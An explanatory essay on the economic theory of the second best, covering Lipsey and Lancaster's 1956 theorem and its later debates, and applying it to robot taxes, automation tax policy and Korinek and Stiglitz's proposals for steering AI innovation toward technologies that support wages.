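# The theory of the second best in AI regulation and the steering of AI innovation

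## The theorem of 1956 and the dispute over piecemeal policy

The theory of the second best is a result in welfare economics, the branch of economics that judges policies by how well off they leave people. It says that if one of the conditions for an ideal outcome cannot hold, meeting the remaining conditions is in general no longer the best course, and correcting one fault while others stay in place can make matters worse. Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster, two young economists at the London School of Economics, proved this in *The General Theory of Second Best* (1956). In recent years the idea has appeared in arguments about taxing robots, steering AI research and regulating AI developers. Some of those arguments follow from the theorem, some depend on a particular model, and some only borrow the idea.

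An economy is Pareto optimal when nobody can gain without somebody else losing. This requires several conditions to hold at once. The best known is that the price of each good equals its marginal cost, which is the cost of making one more unit, including any harm to bystanders. When the price is higher, some people go without a good that they value at more than it costs to make.

The first best is the best outcome possible when only resources and technology limit the choice. A distortion is anything that keeps a condition of the first best from being met, such as a monopoly, a tax or unpriced pollution. The second best is the best outcome possible when at least one of those conditions cannot be met. Piecemeal policy means correcting one distortion while leaving others in place.

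According to the entry on the subject in The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics (2008), until 1956 most economists thought piecemeal policy was obviously fine and that price should be set equal to marginal cost wherever possible, regardless of conditions elsewhere. Lipsey and Lancaster replied that once one condition for a Pareto optimum cannot be met, "the other Paretian conditions, although still attainable, are, in general, no longer desirable."

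### A polluting monopolist

For example, take a market supplied by a single firm. Buyers will take Q units at a price of 100 − Q, each unit costs the firm 20 to make, and the pollution from each unit does 30 of damage to the neighbours. The full cost of a unit is therefore 50, and total welfare (the most buyers would pay for the units, less their full cost) is 50Q − Q²/2. This market has two distortions, the monopoly and the unpriced pollution.

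| Policy | Output | Price | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave both distortions alone | 40 | 60 | 1,200 |
| End the monopoly only | 80 | 20 | 800 |
| Tax the pollution at 30 per unit only | 25 | 75 | 937.5 |
| Do both | 50 | 50 | 1,250 |

Each reform is correct in textbook economics, but either one alone does damage. The monopolist restricts output to keep the price up, which also holds down pollution. Competition removes that restriction, and output rises too far. The tax cuts the output of a firm that was already producing too little.

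These results depend on the size of the damage. If it were 10 per unit instead of 30, ending the monopoly alone would raise welfare from 2,000 to 2,400. That reform raises welfare when the damage is below 20 per unit and lowers it when the damage is above 20. A tax equal to the damage, with the monopoly left in place, lowers welfare for any damage below about 53. The example therefore proves that a piecemeal reform can backfire, but it can't be used to estimate how often that happens.

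This example is also simpler than the cases Lipsey and Lancaster had in mind. With only one good, a single well-chosen instrument can still reach the first best. A *subsidy* of 20 per unit would get this monopolist to produce exactly 50. The general theorem is about economies where no such correction is available.

### Where the theorem came from

Several economists had come close to the theorem before 1956. Paul Samuelson noted in *Foundations of Economic Analysis* (1947) that when some optimum conditions fail, there is no presumption in favour of meeting the others. James Meade worked through many particular cases in *Trade and Welfare* (1955), which also supplied the name "second best". In the same year, Andrew Ozga showed that one country's move to free trade can lower world income if other countries keep their tariffs.

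Lipsey (2007), in *Reflections on the general theory of second best at its golden jubilee*, recalls realising, while reading Ozga, that people kept discovering the same result in different settings. Samuelson's book had led Lancaster to a similar doubt, and he wrote out a proof. Harry Johnson, an editor of the *Review of Economic Studies*, got Lipsey and Lancaster to write a joint paper. Gradoz (2025), in *A Note on the Origins of The General Theory of Second Best*, shows that the three disagreed about the credit. Lancaster remembered a simultaneous discovery, with Meade's new book in the background, while Johnson claimed in a 1972 letter that the idea was Lipsey's and, really, Johnson's own.

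Lipsey and Lancaster published the theorem quickly, and Lipsey concedes that the 1956 printing has an embarrassing number of algebra slips, including in the general proof. According to Gradoz, both later reprinted the corrected text from Farrell's 1973 collection, *Readings in Welfare Economics*.

### The proof

With the algebra corrected, the argument is short. Let F be whatever we want to maximise, depending on quantities x₁ to xₙ, and let G = 0 be the limit that resources and technology set. Fᵢ is the change in F from a little more of good i, and Gᵢ is the corresponding change in G.

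**Step 1.** With no other constraint, the standard method of Lagrange multipliers gives Fᵢ = λGᵢ for every good. Dividing by the same equation for good n removes the multiplier λ:

Fᵢ/Fₙ = Gᵢ/Gₙ

These are the first-best conditions. If F is consumers' satisfaction and G describes production, they require that the amount of good n consumers would give up for one more unit of good i equals the amount that must be given up to produce that unit.

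**Step 2.** Now suppose that something blocks the condition for good 1, and that nobody can remove it:

F₁/Fₙ = k·G₁/Gₙ, with k not equal to 1

A monopoly in good 1 makes k greater than 1.

**Step 3.** Maximise F again, subject to both constraints. The expression to maximise is now

F − λ′G − μ(F₁/Fₙ − k·G₁/Gₙ)

**Step 4.** The new constraint contains derivatives of F and G, so differentiating it brings in second derivatives. For each good i,

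Fᵢ = λ′Gᵢ + μ(Aᵢ − kBᵢ)

where Aᵢ = (FₙF₁ᵢ − F₁Fₙᵢ)/Fₙ², and Bᵢ is the same expression with G in place of F. The cross-derivative F₁ᵢ measures how having more of good i changes the value of a little more of good 1. Broadly, it is positive for complements, like printers and ink, and negative for substitutes.

**Step 5.** Divide by the equation for good n:

Fᵢ/Fₙ = [Gᵢ + (μ/λ′)(Aᵢ − kBᵢ)] / [Gₙ + (μ/λ′)(Aₙ − kBₙ)]

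The old rule, Fᵢ/Fₙ = Gᵢ/Gₙ, returns only if μ = 0 or if the extra terms happen to be in the same proportion as Gᵢ and Gₙ. μ cannot be 0, because the rule would then hold for good 1 too, which the constraint rules out. Matching proportions would be a coincidence, which is why the theorem includes the qualification "in general".

Whether good i should now sell above or below its marginal cost depends on the cross-derivatives, which theory alone does not determine. Even knowing their signs rarely settles the question. Lipsey and Lancaster examined the eight possible combinations of complements and substitutes in the easy case of linear technology, and only one gave a definite answer.

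To get a usable rule, they had to specify a model. Labour makes three goods at constant cost, consumers' satisfaction is a product of powers of the three quantities, a monopoly controls the first good, and the state runs the industry making the second. In this model, the state industry should charge more than marginal cost (relative to the third good), but with a smaller markup than the monopoly's. Suppose consumers care equally about all three goods and the monopolist charges double its cost. The state industry should then charge a third above cost. If it sold at cost, as the first-best rule requires, it would absorb 40 per cent of the workforce instead of the ideal third, and the monopolised industry would shrink further. These results depend on the assumed tastes and technology, whereas the theorem alone shows only that the first-best price is wrong.

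The proof applies beyond markets. F can be any smooth function, and Lipsey and Lancaster note that their theory covers all kinds of maximisation problems. *The General Theory of Second Best Is More General Than You Think* applies it to the choice of moral and political principles. The proof does require a definite objective, a constraint that cannot be removed, and some interaction between the condition it blocks and the others.

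Lipsey and Lancaster sometimes claimed more than they had proved. They discuss an economy with one tightly controlled sector and one that is almost free of control, where one camp wants to extend control and the other to relax it. They conclude that both camps are right, because such an uneven arrangement is unlikely to be near a second-best optimum and either change would move the economy towards one. That may be a sensible hunch, but it does not follow from the theorem, which gives no general presumption in favour of evenness across sectors. They acknowledge this a few pages earlier, when discussing economies in which every industry is monopolised to the same degree.

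### When first-best rules survive

The result depends on interaction between goods, so it has exceptions. If good i has no link to good 1 or good n, in consumption or production, all the cross-derivatives for good i are zero, and Step 4 reduces to Fᵢ = λ′Gᵢ. For any two such goods i and j, the ordinary rule Fᵢ/Fⱼ = Gᵢ/Gⱼ still holds. A distortion in one part of the economy therefore gives no reason to depart from first-best rules within another part that has no links to it.

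Otto Davis and Andrew Whinston developed this point, usually called separability, in papers of 1965 and 1967. They thought it neither feasible nor helpful to analyze the entire economy for every policy question, and looked for conditions under which one could solve a part and ignore the rest. Lipsey accepts the logic, and says that he and Lancaster meant to exclude such cases by assuming an economy where everything depends on everything else. He objects on empirical grounds, because he knows of few if any demonstrated cases of separability.

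In 1971 Arnold Harberger argued that a policy change needs second-best analysis only in those activities that it affects and that are also seriously distorted, and he judged the overlap to be small. Lipsey would put the share of distorted activities close to 100 per cent, pointing out that most firms set their own prices and that externalities and missing information are everywhere. Neither estimate is a measurement. The disagreement is about facts and has to be settled case by case.

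### What to do when you don't know

Yew-Kwang Ng argued in 1977 that if the interactions exist but their direction is unknown, the policy maker should follow first-best rules after all. He called this "third best". Lipsey (2017), in *Generality Versus Context Specificity*, explains the reasoning using a curve that plots welfare against the tax on some good. In an otherwise undistorted economy, the curve peaks at a tax of zero. A distortion elsewhere moves the peak left or right, in a direction unknown to the policy maker. Ng assumes that the curve is concave, so each further step away from the peak reduces welfare more than the last. A small move away from zero is then as likely to be right as wrong, but a wrong move lowers welfare by more than a right move raises it, so welfare is higher on average if the tax stays at zero.

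The first of Lipsey's two replies is that the curve cannot be concave throughout, because a tax high enough to end peanut sales would not reduce the community's welfare to zero. This is true but does not seem to matter much, because in his own numerical example the curve changes shape only at a tax of about 106 per cent, which he admits is of little practical interest.

The other reply is more serious. Ng's policy maker starts at the first-best setting just after the rest of the economy has been distorted. No real official has ever been in that position, since actual taxes and prices already differ from their first-best levels. If the same argument starts from current taxes and prices, it supports leaving them unchanged, so on this reading total ignorance favours the status quo over the first-best rule.

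Both conclusions follow from their premises, which differ on what an ignorant official should believe. Ng's official thinks the ideal tax is as likely to be above zero as below it. Lipsey's thinks it is as likely to be above today's tax as below it. For a good taxed at 50 per cent, these are very different beliefs, and neither amounts to knowing nothing. Lipsey's example suggests when each might be right. Three goods matter equally to consumers, and one of them carries a 10 per cent tax that nobody can repeal. The best tax on a second good is then 4.8 per cent. Abolishing an existing tax on that good lowers welfare if the tax is below 9.8 per cent and raises it if the tax is higher. In that model, at least, the first-best rule is a decent guide for removing extreme distortions but a poor one for removing small ones.

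Ng also worried that second-best theory would paralyse policy. He argued that we should tax a factory that pours out smoke, even if we understand none of its links with the rest of the economy. Lipsey (2017), in *Economic Policy With and Without Maximizing Rules*, agrees about the tax and denies that his theorem ever implied otherwise. He calls the result "purely negative" because it shows that first-best rules should not be used as piecemeal guides, but does not imply that policymakers must solve the entire economy before acting. He adds that he would never have given policy advice if he had believed that, and that the smoke case is not one of ignorance, since we know which direction we want to move in.

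That last step is a bit hasty, because we can know that there should be less smoke without knowing that a tax will raise total welfare. In the example of the polluting monopolist, the tax reduces pollution but welfare falls from 1,200 to 937.5. A tax that led the firm to fit filters, instead of just producing less, could turn out better. Lipsey can avoid the difficulty because he gives up the goal of maximising total welfare. He would have economists work on narrower questions, such as the cheapest way to cut emissions by a given amount, then look for the most obvious side effects and use judgement about the rest.

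Most later public economists took a different approach, which Boadway (2017) recounts in *Second-Best Theory*. They kept the broad objective but made the obstacle explicit, such as a tax the government cannot levy or a fact about taxpayers it cannot observe, and then solved for the best policy given that obstacle. This method yields definite advice, including on when to leave a first-best condition alone. Lipsey objects that any such model includes only a few of the very many distortions that exist, and that nobody knows whether its advice would still hold if the others were added.

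## Robot taxes and excessive automation, 2017 to 2026

In February 2017 Bill Gates proposed taxing robots that take people's jobs, to replace the income tax those people had paid. A robot tax here means a tax on machines or software that replace workers, beyond the tax on other capital. Public economists already had a standard argument against such a tax, based on a second-best model of the kind Boadway describes.

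### Why robots might go untaxed

In 1971 Peter Diamond and James Mirrlees, in *Optimal Taxation and Public Production I*, studied a government that wants to redistribute income but cannot reach the first best because it cannot levy lump-sum taxes tailored to each person. It can, however, tax every good and every kind of labour at any rate it chooses. Diamond and Mirrlees proved that, under fairly weak conditions, the best such tax system keeps production efficient, meaning that the economy gets the most output from its inputs, regardless of who receives that output.

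The best tax system can't leave the economy producing less than it could. If it did, the government could pay every household a slightly larger cash grant. Demand would shift only a little, and the slack in production would cover it. Everyone would be better off, so the original tax system wouldn't have been the best.

It follows that the government should not tax goods that firms sell to each other. A tax on welding robots ends up in the price of cars. The government could raise the same revenue by taxing cars, with the same effect on buyers, and carmakers would have no reason to switch to a costlier way of welding.

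Diamond and Mirrlees's result does not contradict Lipsey and Lancaster's theorem, which allows for exceptions. In the Diamond-Mirrlees model, the government can set the prices consumers face independently of the prices firms face, so a fault on the consumers' side gives no reason to disturb production. The result resembles separability, except that here the separation comes from the tax system.

The theorem holds only if the government can tax every good and every kind of labour separately, private firms earn no untaxed profits, and taxes are set at their best levels. Each of the main arguments for a robot tax assumes that the government lacks some of the necessary tax instruments or has set its taxes badly.

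### Redistribution when the tax office sees only income

Governments can observe what people earn but can't easily set a separate tax rate for each kind of worker. *Should Robots Be Taxed?* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2017) models a robot tax under this constraint. Robots replace routine workers and make non-routine workers more productive, while everyone faces the same income tax schedule. If the government is generous to people on routine incomes, a non-routine worker can work fewer hours, earn the same income and collect the same benefit, which limits how generous the government can be. A robot tax narrows the wage gap, so non-routine workers gain less from doing this and the government can do more for routine workers. The best tax balances this extra redistribution against the lost output.

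The mechanism requires the two kinds of labour to be imperfect substitutes. If non-routine workers did the same work as routine workers, only faster, a robot tax could not change relative wages, and policy should keep production efficient.

Rebelo and colleagues estimated the tax by fitting a model with overlapping generations to US data. In the model, people choose an occupation before they start work and cannot switch later. In the December 2020 version, the best robot tax is 5.1 per cent in the decade from 2018, 2.2 per cent in the decade from 2028, 0.6 per cent in the decade from 2038, and zero after that. They put the actual effective rate after the US tax reform of 2017 at 1.8 per cent.

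The tax disappears as today's routine workers retire. They chose their occupation long ago, so helping them does not affect anyone's choice, but generous treatment of future routine workers would encourage young people to enter occupations that robots are taking over. The plan requires the government to commit to it, because at every later date some routine workers will be unable to switch occupations, and a government free to reconsider would want to tax robots again.

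Gates's own reason for a robot tax, to replace lost revenue, does not apply in the model because automation raises both output and total tax revenue.

Uwe Thuemmel added a third group, manual workers whose jobs are not routine. Routine workers then tend to be in the middle of the wage distribution, and a robot tax can narrow the wage gap above them while widening the gap below, so the best policy may be a tax or a subsidy. Thuemmel (2018) calculated a positive tax for the US that becomes negligible as robots get cheaper. The published version, *Optimal Taxation of Robots* (Thuemmel 2023), has a subsidy while robots are expensive and a tax as they get cheaper. Although the recommended path changed substantially, most of the welfare gain comes from adjusting the income tax, and taxing robots differently from other equipment adds close to nothing. Thuemmel advised against a robot tax for this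 reason, according to the Tinbergen Institute's *Taxing robots?*.

All these results depend on a detailed model of production. In *Robots, Trade, and Luddism* (2019), Costinot and Werning tried to assume less. They kept the single income tax schedule and let the government tax the suppliers of a new technology, such as robot makers, without restriction. In their formulas, the best tax depends on how much the technology changes wages, whatever the mechanism. One formula does not even require a judgement about how much redistribution is worth. Using existing estimates of how industrial robots affected US wages, they calculated a robot tax of 1 to 3.7 per cent. The same formula gives a tariff on Chinese imports of only 0.03 to 0.11 per cent. Robots and Chinese imports had similar effects on wages, but robots make up a much smaller share of the economy, so taxing them causes less distortion for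 the same effect on wages.

This may also be part of why the tax can shrink as automation spreads. In an example by Costinot and Werning, the government cares only about the worst off, and as machines get cheaper, inequality rises but the best tax on machines falls. The example is a single simple economy, so it shows only that rising inequality need not justify a rising robot tax.

Their other result is more general. If the government can tax the new technology and sets its taxes well, technological progress always raises welfare, and economists can value it exactly as they would in a first-best economy. This is surprising because progress in a distorted economy can worsen a distortion enough to leave people worse off. The result also implies that, in their framework, concern about wages gives no additional reason to tax or subsidise innovation.

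### When the tax code favours machines

In *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?* (2020), Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo set redistribution aside and asked what happens when existing taxes are not at their optimal levels.

For example, suppose a firm can get a task done by paying a worker 100 or by using a machine that costs 115. With a tax of 30 per cent on labour and 5 per cent on machines, the firm compares 130 with 120.75, and automates. Society has spent 115 on something it could have had for 100, a loss of 15. (The taxes themselves only move money around.)

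The obvious remedy is to tax labour and machines at the same rate. If the government cannot cut the labour tax, it can raise the machine tax to just above 13 per cent, which takes the machine's cost past 130 and stops the firm from automating. A machine costing 90 would cost about 102 after tax, so the firm would still adopt it, as it should. But the tax would not prevent all wasteful automation, because a machine costing 110 would cost about 124 after tax and still replace the worker.

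All of this assumes that the wage measures what the worker's time is worth elsewhere. That is reasonable if the worker would otherwise stay at home or do untaxed work worth about 100, but wrong if the worker moves to another taxed job at the same pay. The new employer also pays 130 and presumably gets at least 130 of output in return, so the machine frees working time worth 130 at a cost of 115, a gain of 15. In this example, automation breaks even when half of the displaced working time goes into such jobs.

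The Tax Foundation's *Increasing the Tax Burden on Automation Hurts Workers* similarly objects that Acemoglu and colleagues omit the productive things checkout staff can do once self-checkout machines replace them. This is a fair question, but their model does let workers move between tasks, and total employment still falls. They also assume that workers earn 15 per cent more than their time is worth to them, because people who lose their jobs suffer lasting earnings losses, which most studies put at 5 to 25 per cent. Under that assumption, if the worker in the example ends up without a job, the alternative is worth 85 instead of 100. The loss from automating then doubles to 30, and even the machine costing 90 is slightly wasteful. So whether a machine is wasteful depends heavily on what displaced workers do next.

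Acemoglu and Restrepo's earlier work on "so-so technologies" explains why discouraging some automation might do very little economic harm. Automation displaces workers from tasks, which reduces demand for labour, but it also raises productivity, which increases demand for labour in the remaining tasks. A so-so technology displaces workers while raising productivity only slightly. Firms automate up to the task where a machine is barely cheaper than a worker, so the last tasks they automate always involve so-so technologies. Preventing that automation reduces output by almost nothing, and if taxes are already keeping employment too low, the additional employment is a benefit.

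Acemoglu and colleagues acknowledge an important exception. The argument fails if automation is limited by what machines can do rather than what they cost, because automating the next task may then bring a large gain in productivity. This seems quite relevant to AI, where a new model can make a task much cheaper very quickly.

Acemoglu and colleagues find that the US tax code favours equipment and software over labour. They estimate the effective tax on labour at 25.5 per cent, or 33.5 per cent including the benefits that people lose by working. The effective tax on equipment and software fell from about 20 per cent in 2000 to about 10 per cent in the 2010s and 5 per cent after the 2017 reform. More generous depreciation allowances, which let firms deduct the cost of equipment sooner, account for about half of the decline. The table shows their simulated reforms, with welfare measured as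 an equivalent percentage change in consumption.

| Reform | Labour tax | Capital tax | Automation tax | Employment | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tax system of the 2010s | 25.5% | 10% | None | – | – |
| Best labour and capital taxes | 18.22% | 26.65% | None | +4.02% | +0.38% |
| Add an automation tax only | 25.5% | 10% | 10.15% | +1.14% | +0.09% |
| Add an automation tax, adjust capital tax | 25.5% | 8.39% | 12.9% | +1.59% | +0.14% |
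| Add an automation tax, adjust labour tax | 24.89% | 10% | 13.07% | +1.96% | +0.18% |

When the labour and capital taxes are both right, the best automation tax is zero, as Diamond and Mirrlees would predict. The row that adjusts the capital tax illustrates second-best reasoning. At 10 per cent, the capital tax is far below its ideal of 26.65 per cent, yet if the labour tax cannot change, the best response is to *cut* the capital tax further and add an automation tax. Raising the capital tax alone towards its ideal rate might not help. Cheaper capital helps workers when firms use it in tasks that machines already do, because this raises demand for the tasks that people still do. The automation tax keeps machines from spreading into those tasks.

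The high ideal tax rate on capital depends on an assumption about how much the supply of capital responds to taxes. Acemoglu and colleagues assume that it responds about as much as the supply of labour does. Many theoretical models assume an unlimited response in the long run, which implies that capital taxes should be much lower. When Acemoglu and colleagues assume a moderately larger response, they still find that the tax system is biased against labour. However, they estimate that the gain from an automation tax alone is worth less than 0.1 per cent of consumption.

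### Displaced workers who cannot borrow

In *Inefficient Automation*, Beraja and Zorzi (2022) argue that firms can automate too quickly even if the government has no wish to redistribute. Displaced workers need time to retrain or find a new occupation, and much of the gain in output comes only after they have. Their incomes are low in the meantime and they can't borrow enough against their future earnings, so they value money now much more than the market interest rate implies. Firms use that interest rate to compare the costs of automation with its later benefits, so they give too much weight to gains that come late.

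In Beraja and Zorzi's basic model, the government should tax automation while workers are changing occupations and stop once they have finished. Their simulations include unemployment benefits and a progressive income tax, and slowing automation still produces large welfare gains.

Diamond and Mirrlees had considered consumers who can save but not borrow, and expected their result to hold. That is compatible with Beraja and Zorzi's position. According to Beraja and Zorzi, taxes and transfers that fully relieved the borrowing limits would restore efficiency without a tax on automation, so the tax substitutes for transfers that the government cannot make. They also say that the best policy in their model preserves production efficiency. It gives up some later output for more consumption sooner, when displaced workers need it most. Their argument is therefore about the *speed* of automation,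 and the case for the tax weakens as support for displaced workers improves.

### Robots, compute and tokens in 2026

Recent work is mostly sceptical of taxing robots for revenue or long-run redistribution. In *Optimal Taxation in the Automation Era*, Nakatani and Miyamoto modelled the US economy with skilled workers, unskilled workers and owners of capital, and looked for the best long-run rate of one tax at a time. In the April 2026 version, the best robot tax is zero. In the July version, it is still zero unless robots become better substitutes for unskilled workers than they are now. Their advice on consumption taxes changed from a cut in April to an increase in July.

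Rebelo and colleagues also found a long-run rate of zero, but they and Beraja and Zorzi would tax automation during the transition. The 2026 result compares only long-run outcomes, so it is evidence against a permanent robot tax but has little bearing on a temporary one.

Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, applied Diamond and Mirrlees's reasoning to taxes on robots, compute (the hardware that runs AI) and tokens (small units of text or other data that AI models process and generate). They consider two stages. In the first, AI displaces much human labour, but people still consume most of what the economy produces. They argue that the government should then tax AI services when households buy them and exempt businesses. A family would pay tax on a robotic cleaning service or a chatbot subscription, but a company using the same model to write software would not.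 Value-added taxes already work this way. Taxes on compute or robots would discourage investment, so Korinek and Lockwood treat them as a fallback in case consumption taxes are hard to collect. They support taxing monopoly profits, such as those of a dominant chip maker, because a tax on returns beyond those needed to make an investment worthwhile does not deter it.

In the second stage, autonomous AI systems produce most of the value and use a growing share of it for purposes other than human consumption. A consumption tax would not reach that share, so the government would have to tax the AI systems' capital directly. In a simple version of the model, the best tax rate equals the rate at which people discount the future, commonly put at around 4 per cent. This result depends on assumptions about a very different economy, so it does not support a compute tax today.

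Korinek and Lockwood allow a second-best exception for the period before labour loses most of its value. They cite Korinek and Stiglitz's argument that a robot tax can be worthwhile when redistribution is costly, because it directs innovation towards technologies that complement workers.

### What counts as a robot

A robot tax also needs a definition of a robot. Rebelo and colleagues use the word for any input that replaces routine workers and complements non-routine ones, which could include a spreadsheet. Costinot and Werning's range of 1 to 3.7 per cent comes from data on industrial robots, and there is no good reason to apply it to software. The automation tax of Acemoglu and colleagues is even harder to administer because it falls on capital only in tasks where people retain an advantage. The tax office would need to know what each machine is used for. The same language model can help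 one employee draft letters and replace another, and a firm would have an incentive to report the first use.

One reply is to remove the existing tax bias toward automation, which avoids having to define a robot. In an interview quoted in Skidmore's *Does the U.S. Tax Code Favor Automation?* (2020), Acemoglu praised this approach for leaving automation decisions to the private sector while ending the "artificial incentives" that depreciation rules create. This would be convincing if governments could also cut labour taxes, but if they cannot, Acemoglu's own simulations favour a targeted automation tax over a higher tax on all capital.

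Thuemmel's results suggest the simpler answer of treating robots like other equipment, since taxing them at a separate rate gains almost nothing. Korinek and Lockwood's proposal also mostly avoids the problem, because a value-added tax depends on who buys a service, not on whether a robot provides it. But a tax that exempts businesses does not affect a firm's choice between a worker and a machine, and Acemoglu and colleagues want to change that choice.

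In 2018 South Korea cut its tax credit for large firms' investment in automation from 7 to 3 per cent, which raised the cost of robots using a category already in the tax code. Robot installations fell in the affected industries, according to *Industries Impacted by Quasi Robot Tax South Korea Reduced Industrial Robot Installations* (2026). Its publisher, ITIF, is a think tank that opposes robot taxes and presents the fall as a warning. The fall shows that firms respond to such a change, but every model that favours a robot tax predicts the same response. Fewer robots could mean either less wasteful automation or less progress.

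## Steering AI innovation when redistribution is costly, 2020 to 2026

A robot tax affects how many machines firms buy, and it may also affect which machines people invent. The economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz have worked on that second possibility since 2020. They study steering, which means influencing which technologies people develop, rather than how fast they develop them or whom the government compensates afterwards. *Steering Technological Progress* (Korinek and Stiglitz, 2022), a set of conference slides, contrasts Google Maps, which has enabled millions of people to earn money as drivers, with Waymo's driverless cars, which threaten to put millions out of work.

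### Choosing technology for its effect on wages

An early draft, Korinek and Stiglitz (2020), describes a simple economy in which people own labour, capital or both, and live on what the market pays for these. Firms choose the most profitable of the available technologies. Under perfect competition, this is also the technology that yields the most output. Korinek and Stiglitz ask whether a planner who cares about the distribution of income would choose a different one.

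A planner who can redistribute income at no cost chooses the technology that maximises output and then redistributes the proceeds. Without transfers, she can affect incomes only through the choice of technology, and she will usually accept slightly lower output in return for higher wages. A small move away from the most productive technology barely reduces output, because output is flat at its peak, but it can change wages noticeably. Production efficiency is therefore no longer the right target, as in other second-best problems.

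Korinek and Stiglitz derive a tax on each technology, which becomes a subsidy when it is negative:

Tax = −(effect of the technology on factor prices) × (covariance of marginal utility with factor ownership)

Factor prices are wages and the return on capital. Marginal utility is the value of an extra dollar to a person, which is higher for the poor. The covariance is positive for a factor that mostly poor people own and negative for one that mostly rich people own, so it is usually positive for labour and negative for capital. The planner works out the product for each factor and adds them up. A technology that cuts wages and raises the return on capital gets a tax, and one that does the reverse gets a subsidy. (A scaling factor converts the result from utility into money.)

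The formula depends on a value judgement. The untaxed economy in this model is already Pareto optimal, so steering technology makes somebody worse off, usually the owners of capital. A planner who gave their losses enough weight would not steer technology.

The same planner can choose how much to automate. In this version of the model, machines do a fraction A of all tasks, workers do the rest, and capital receives a fraction A of total income. If capital makes up a fraction α of the economy's inputs, output peaks at A = α. The planner's choice lies between α and the weight she puts on capital owners, so the more she cares about workers, the less she automates. If α is 0.4, automating 30 per cent of tasks instead of 40 per cent lowers output by 2.1 per cent, raises workers' income by 14 per cent and reduces capital's income by 27 per cent.

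Making workers more productive is a less reliable way to help them. Korinek and Stiglitz think it more realistic that labour and capital are hard to substitute for each other. In that case, an innovation that lets each worker do more has much the same effect as adding workers, and wages fall relative to the return on capital. Korinek and Stiglitz (2021) suggest that something like this happened to drivers when ride-hailing apps cut the time spent looking for passengers. In such cases, the planner should favour innovations that make capital more productive. This argument is somewhat at odds with their main example of labour-friendly AI, the intelligent assistant, which they also classify as making labour more productive.

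Part of their case for steering holds even if transfers are easy. Firms have a reason to prefer technologies that make workers easy to replace, even if those technologies are somewhat less productive, because replaceable workers have little bargaining power. Steering firms away from those technologies could raise both wages and output.

### When transfers leak

Governments make transfers, but taxes and benefits cost money to run and change how people behave. Korinek and Stiglitz (2025) added these costs to the model. The planner then advances a technology only as long as the extra output covers the cost of redistributing the gains. If transfers cost nothing, the planner maximises output.

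This example uses their robot model with simple numbers. Output is K^(1/3)(L+R)^(2/3), where K is capital, L is labour and R is robots that do exactly the same work as people. K and L are both 1, and each robot costs 0.5. Without a tax, firms add robots until the wage falls to 0.5, so workers earn 0.50 and capital earns 0.593.

Now suppose the government is willing to transfer capital's income to workers even though a share l of each dollar is lost in the transfer. It can also tax robots, and workers receive all of that revenue. One more robot raises capital's income by a third of the wage, and a share l of this gain would be lost in transferring it to workers. The best robot tax equals that loss, which is 0.5l/(3 − l), until the tax is high enough that no robots are used. The table shows incomes before any transfer from capital.

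| Leakage | Best robot tax | Robots in use | Workers' income, including robot tax revenue | Capital's income | Total income |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 1.37 | 0.500 | 0.593 | 1.093 |
| 25% | 0.045 | 0.83 | 0.583 | 0.498 | 1.081 |
| 50% | 0.100 | 0.37 | 0.637 | 0.412 | 1.049 |
| 75% or more | 0.167 | 0 | 0.667 | 0.333 | 1.000 |

At 50 per cent leakage, the robot tax raises workers' income to 0.637 and leaves the owners of capital with 0.412. Achieving the same income for workers with transfers alone would mean taking 0.274 from the owners of capital, leaving them with 0.318, so even they should prefer the tax. With no leakage, an equally generous transfer would leave them with 0.455, and they should prefer the transfer.

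These results depend on how much value is lost in redistribution, and from which revenue. If the robot tax revenue also lost half its value before reaching workers, the best tax would already be high enough to end the use of robots, because higher wages would be the only way to help workers without such a loss. At the other extreme, *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026) assumes that people work the same amount whatever the tax. Under that assumption, taxes and subsidies on wages waste nothing, and redistribution alone can let every group of workers gain from AI.

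### As labour loses its value

In the March 2026 version of their paper, Korinek and Stiglitz (2026) say that steering becomes more valuable as technology starts to devalue labour, but less valuable beyond a critical threshold. It becomes more valuable at first because workers need larger transfers as wages fall, and each additional dollar costs more to transfer than the last, so supporting wages saves more. But labour also contributes less and less to output, until no choice of technology makes much difference to what workers earn. For example, a technology that raises pay by 10 per cent is worth $4,000 a year to someone earning $40,000, but only $200 to someone earning $2,000. Past the threshold, the second effect outweighs the first, and the planner should rely more on redistribution.

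Something similar happens in the robot example if the cost of a robot falls from 0.5 to 0.25. The best tax halves at moderate levels of leakage. Even if transfers from capital leaked away completely, the government would tax robots at only 0.125 and keep them in use. Workers would earn about 0.38 in wages and get another 0.58 from the tax, compared with 0.667 in total without robots. The tax would then mainly be a way to raise money for workers. This requires the revenue to reach them, so at least one form of redistribution has to work.

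Technology also affects workers beyond their wages, for instance by making a job safer, duller or more sociable. In the 2021 draft, firms ignore these effects because they pay workers only for what they produce. These effects remain when wages no longer matter much, so they come to dominate the planner's choice. In the 2025 version, people choose how much to work. As pay approaches zero, they give up work they dislike but may keep doing work they enjoy, and the planner favours technologies that improve leisure, consumption and enjoyable work.

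Korinek presents steering as a temporary measure. In the Institute for New Economic Thinking's *Steering AI to Enhance Jobs and Prepare for Future Transformation*, he writes that it would "buy time" to build institutions for an economy in which labour is worth little. One of his suggestions is a small universal income that grows automatically with the income from sources other than labour.

### What developers are asked to assess

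Korinek and Stiglitz suggest several ways to steer, including lower taxes on labour, public research funding that takes account of effects on workers, and a say for unions in which technologies firms adopt. They also hope that developers will steer voluntarily if they understand what their products do to wages. Klinova and Korinek (2021), in *AI and Shared Prosperity*, offer developers seven questions for this purpose:

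1. Which workers will the system displace, and where?
2. For which workers will it create new demand, and where?
3. Will lower prices or better quality increase sales, and will the firm then hire more people?
4. What happens to jobs along the firm's supply chain?
5. Will competitors have to cut staff?
6. Which complementary businesses might the system disrupt?
7. How will wages adjust after all this?

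Klinova and Korinek apply the questions to two products. Customer service chatbots displace agents in countries such as the United States, India and the Philippines. They create fewer jobs than they eliminate, and mostly for graduates, so they probably increase inequality. Driverless grocery delivery also displaces low-paid workers, but it replaces a lot of the unpaid shopping that customers do themselves. Shops need workers to pick and load these extra orders, so many former drivers could find work there.

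They also warn developers not to assume that AI which "augments" workers will not reduce employment. If a tool lets each worker produce 10 per cent more, the firm needs about 9 per cent fewer workers for the same output. Employment stays level only if the firm cuts its price and customers buy roughly 10 per cent more as a result.

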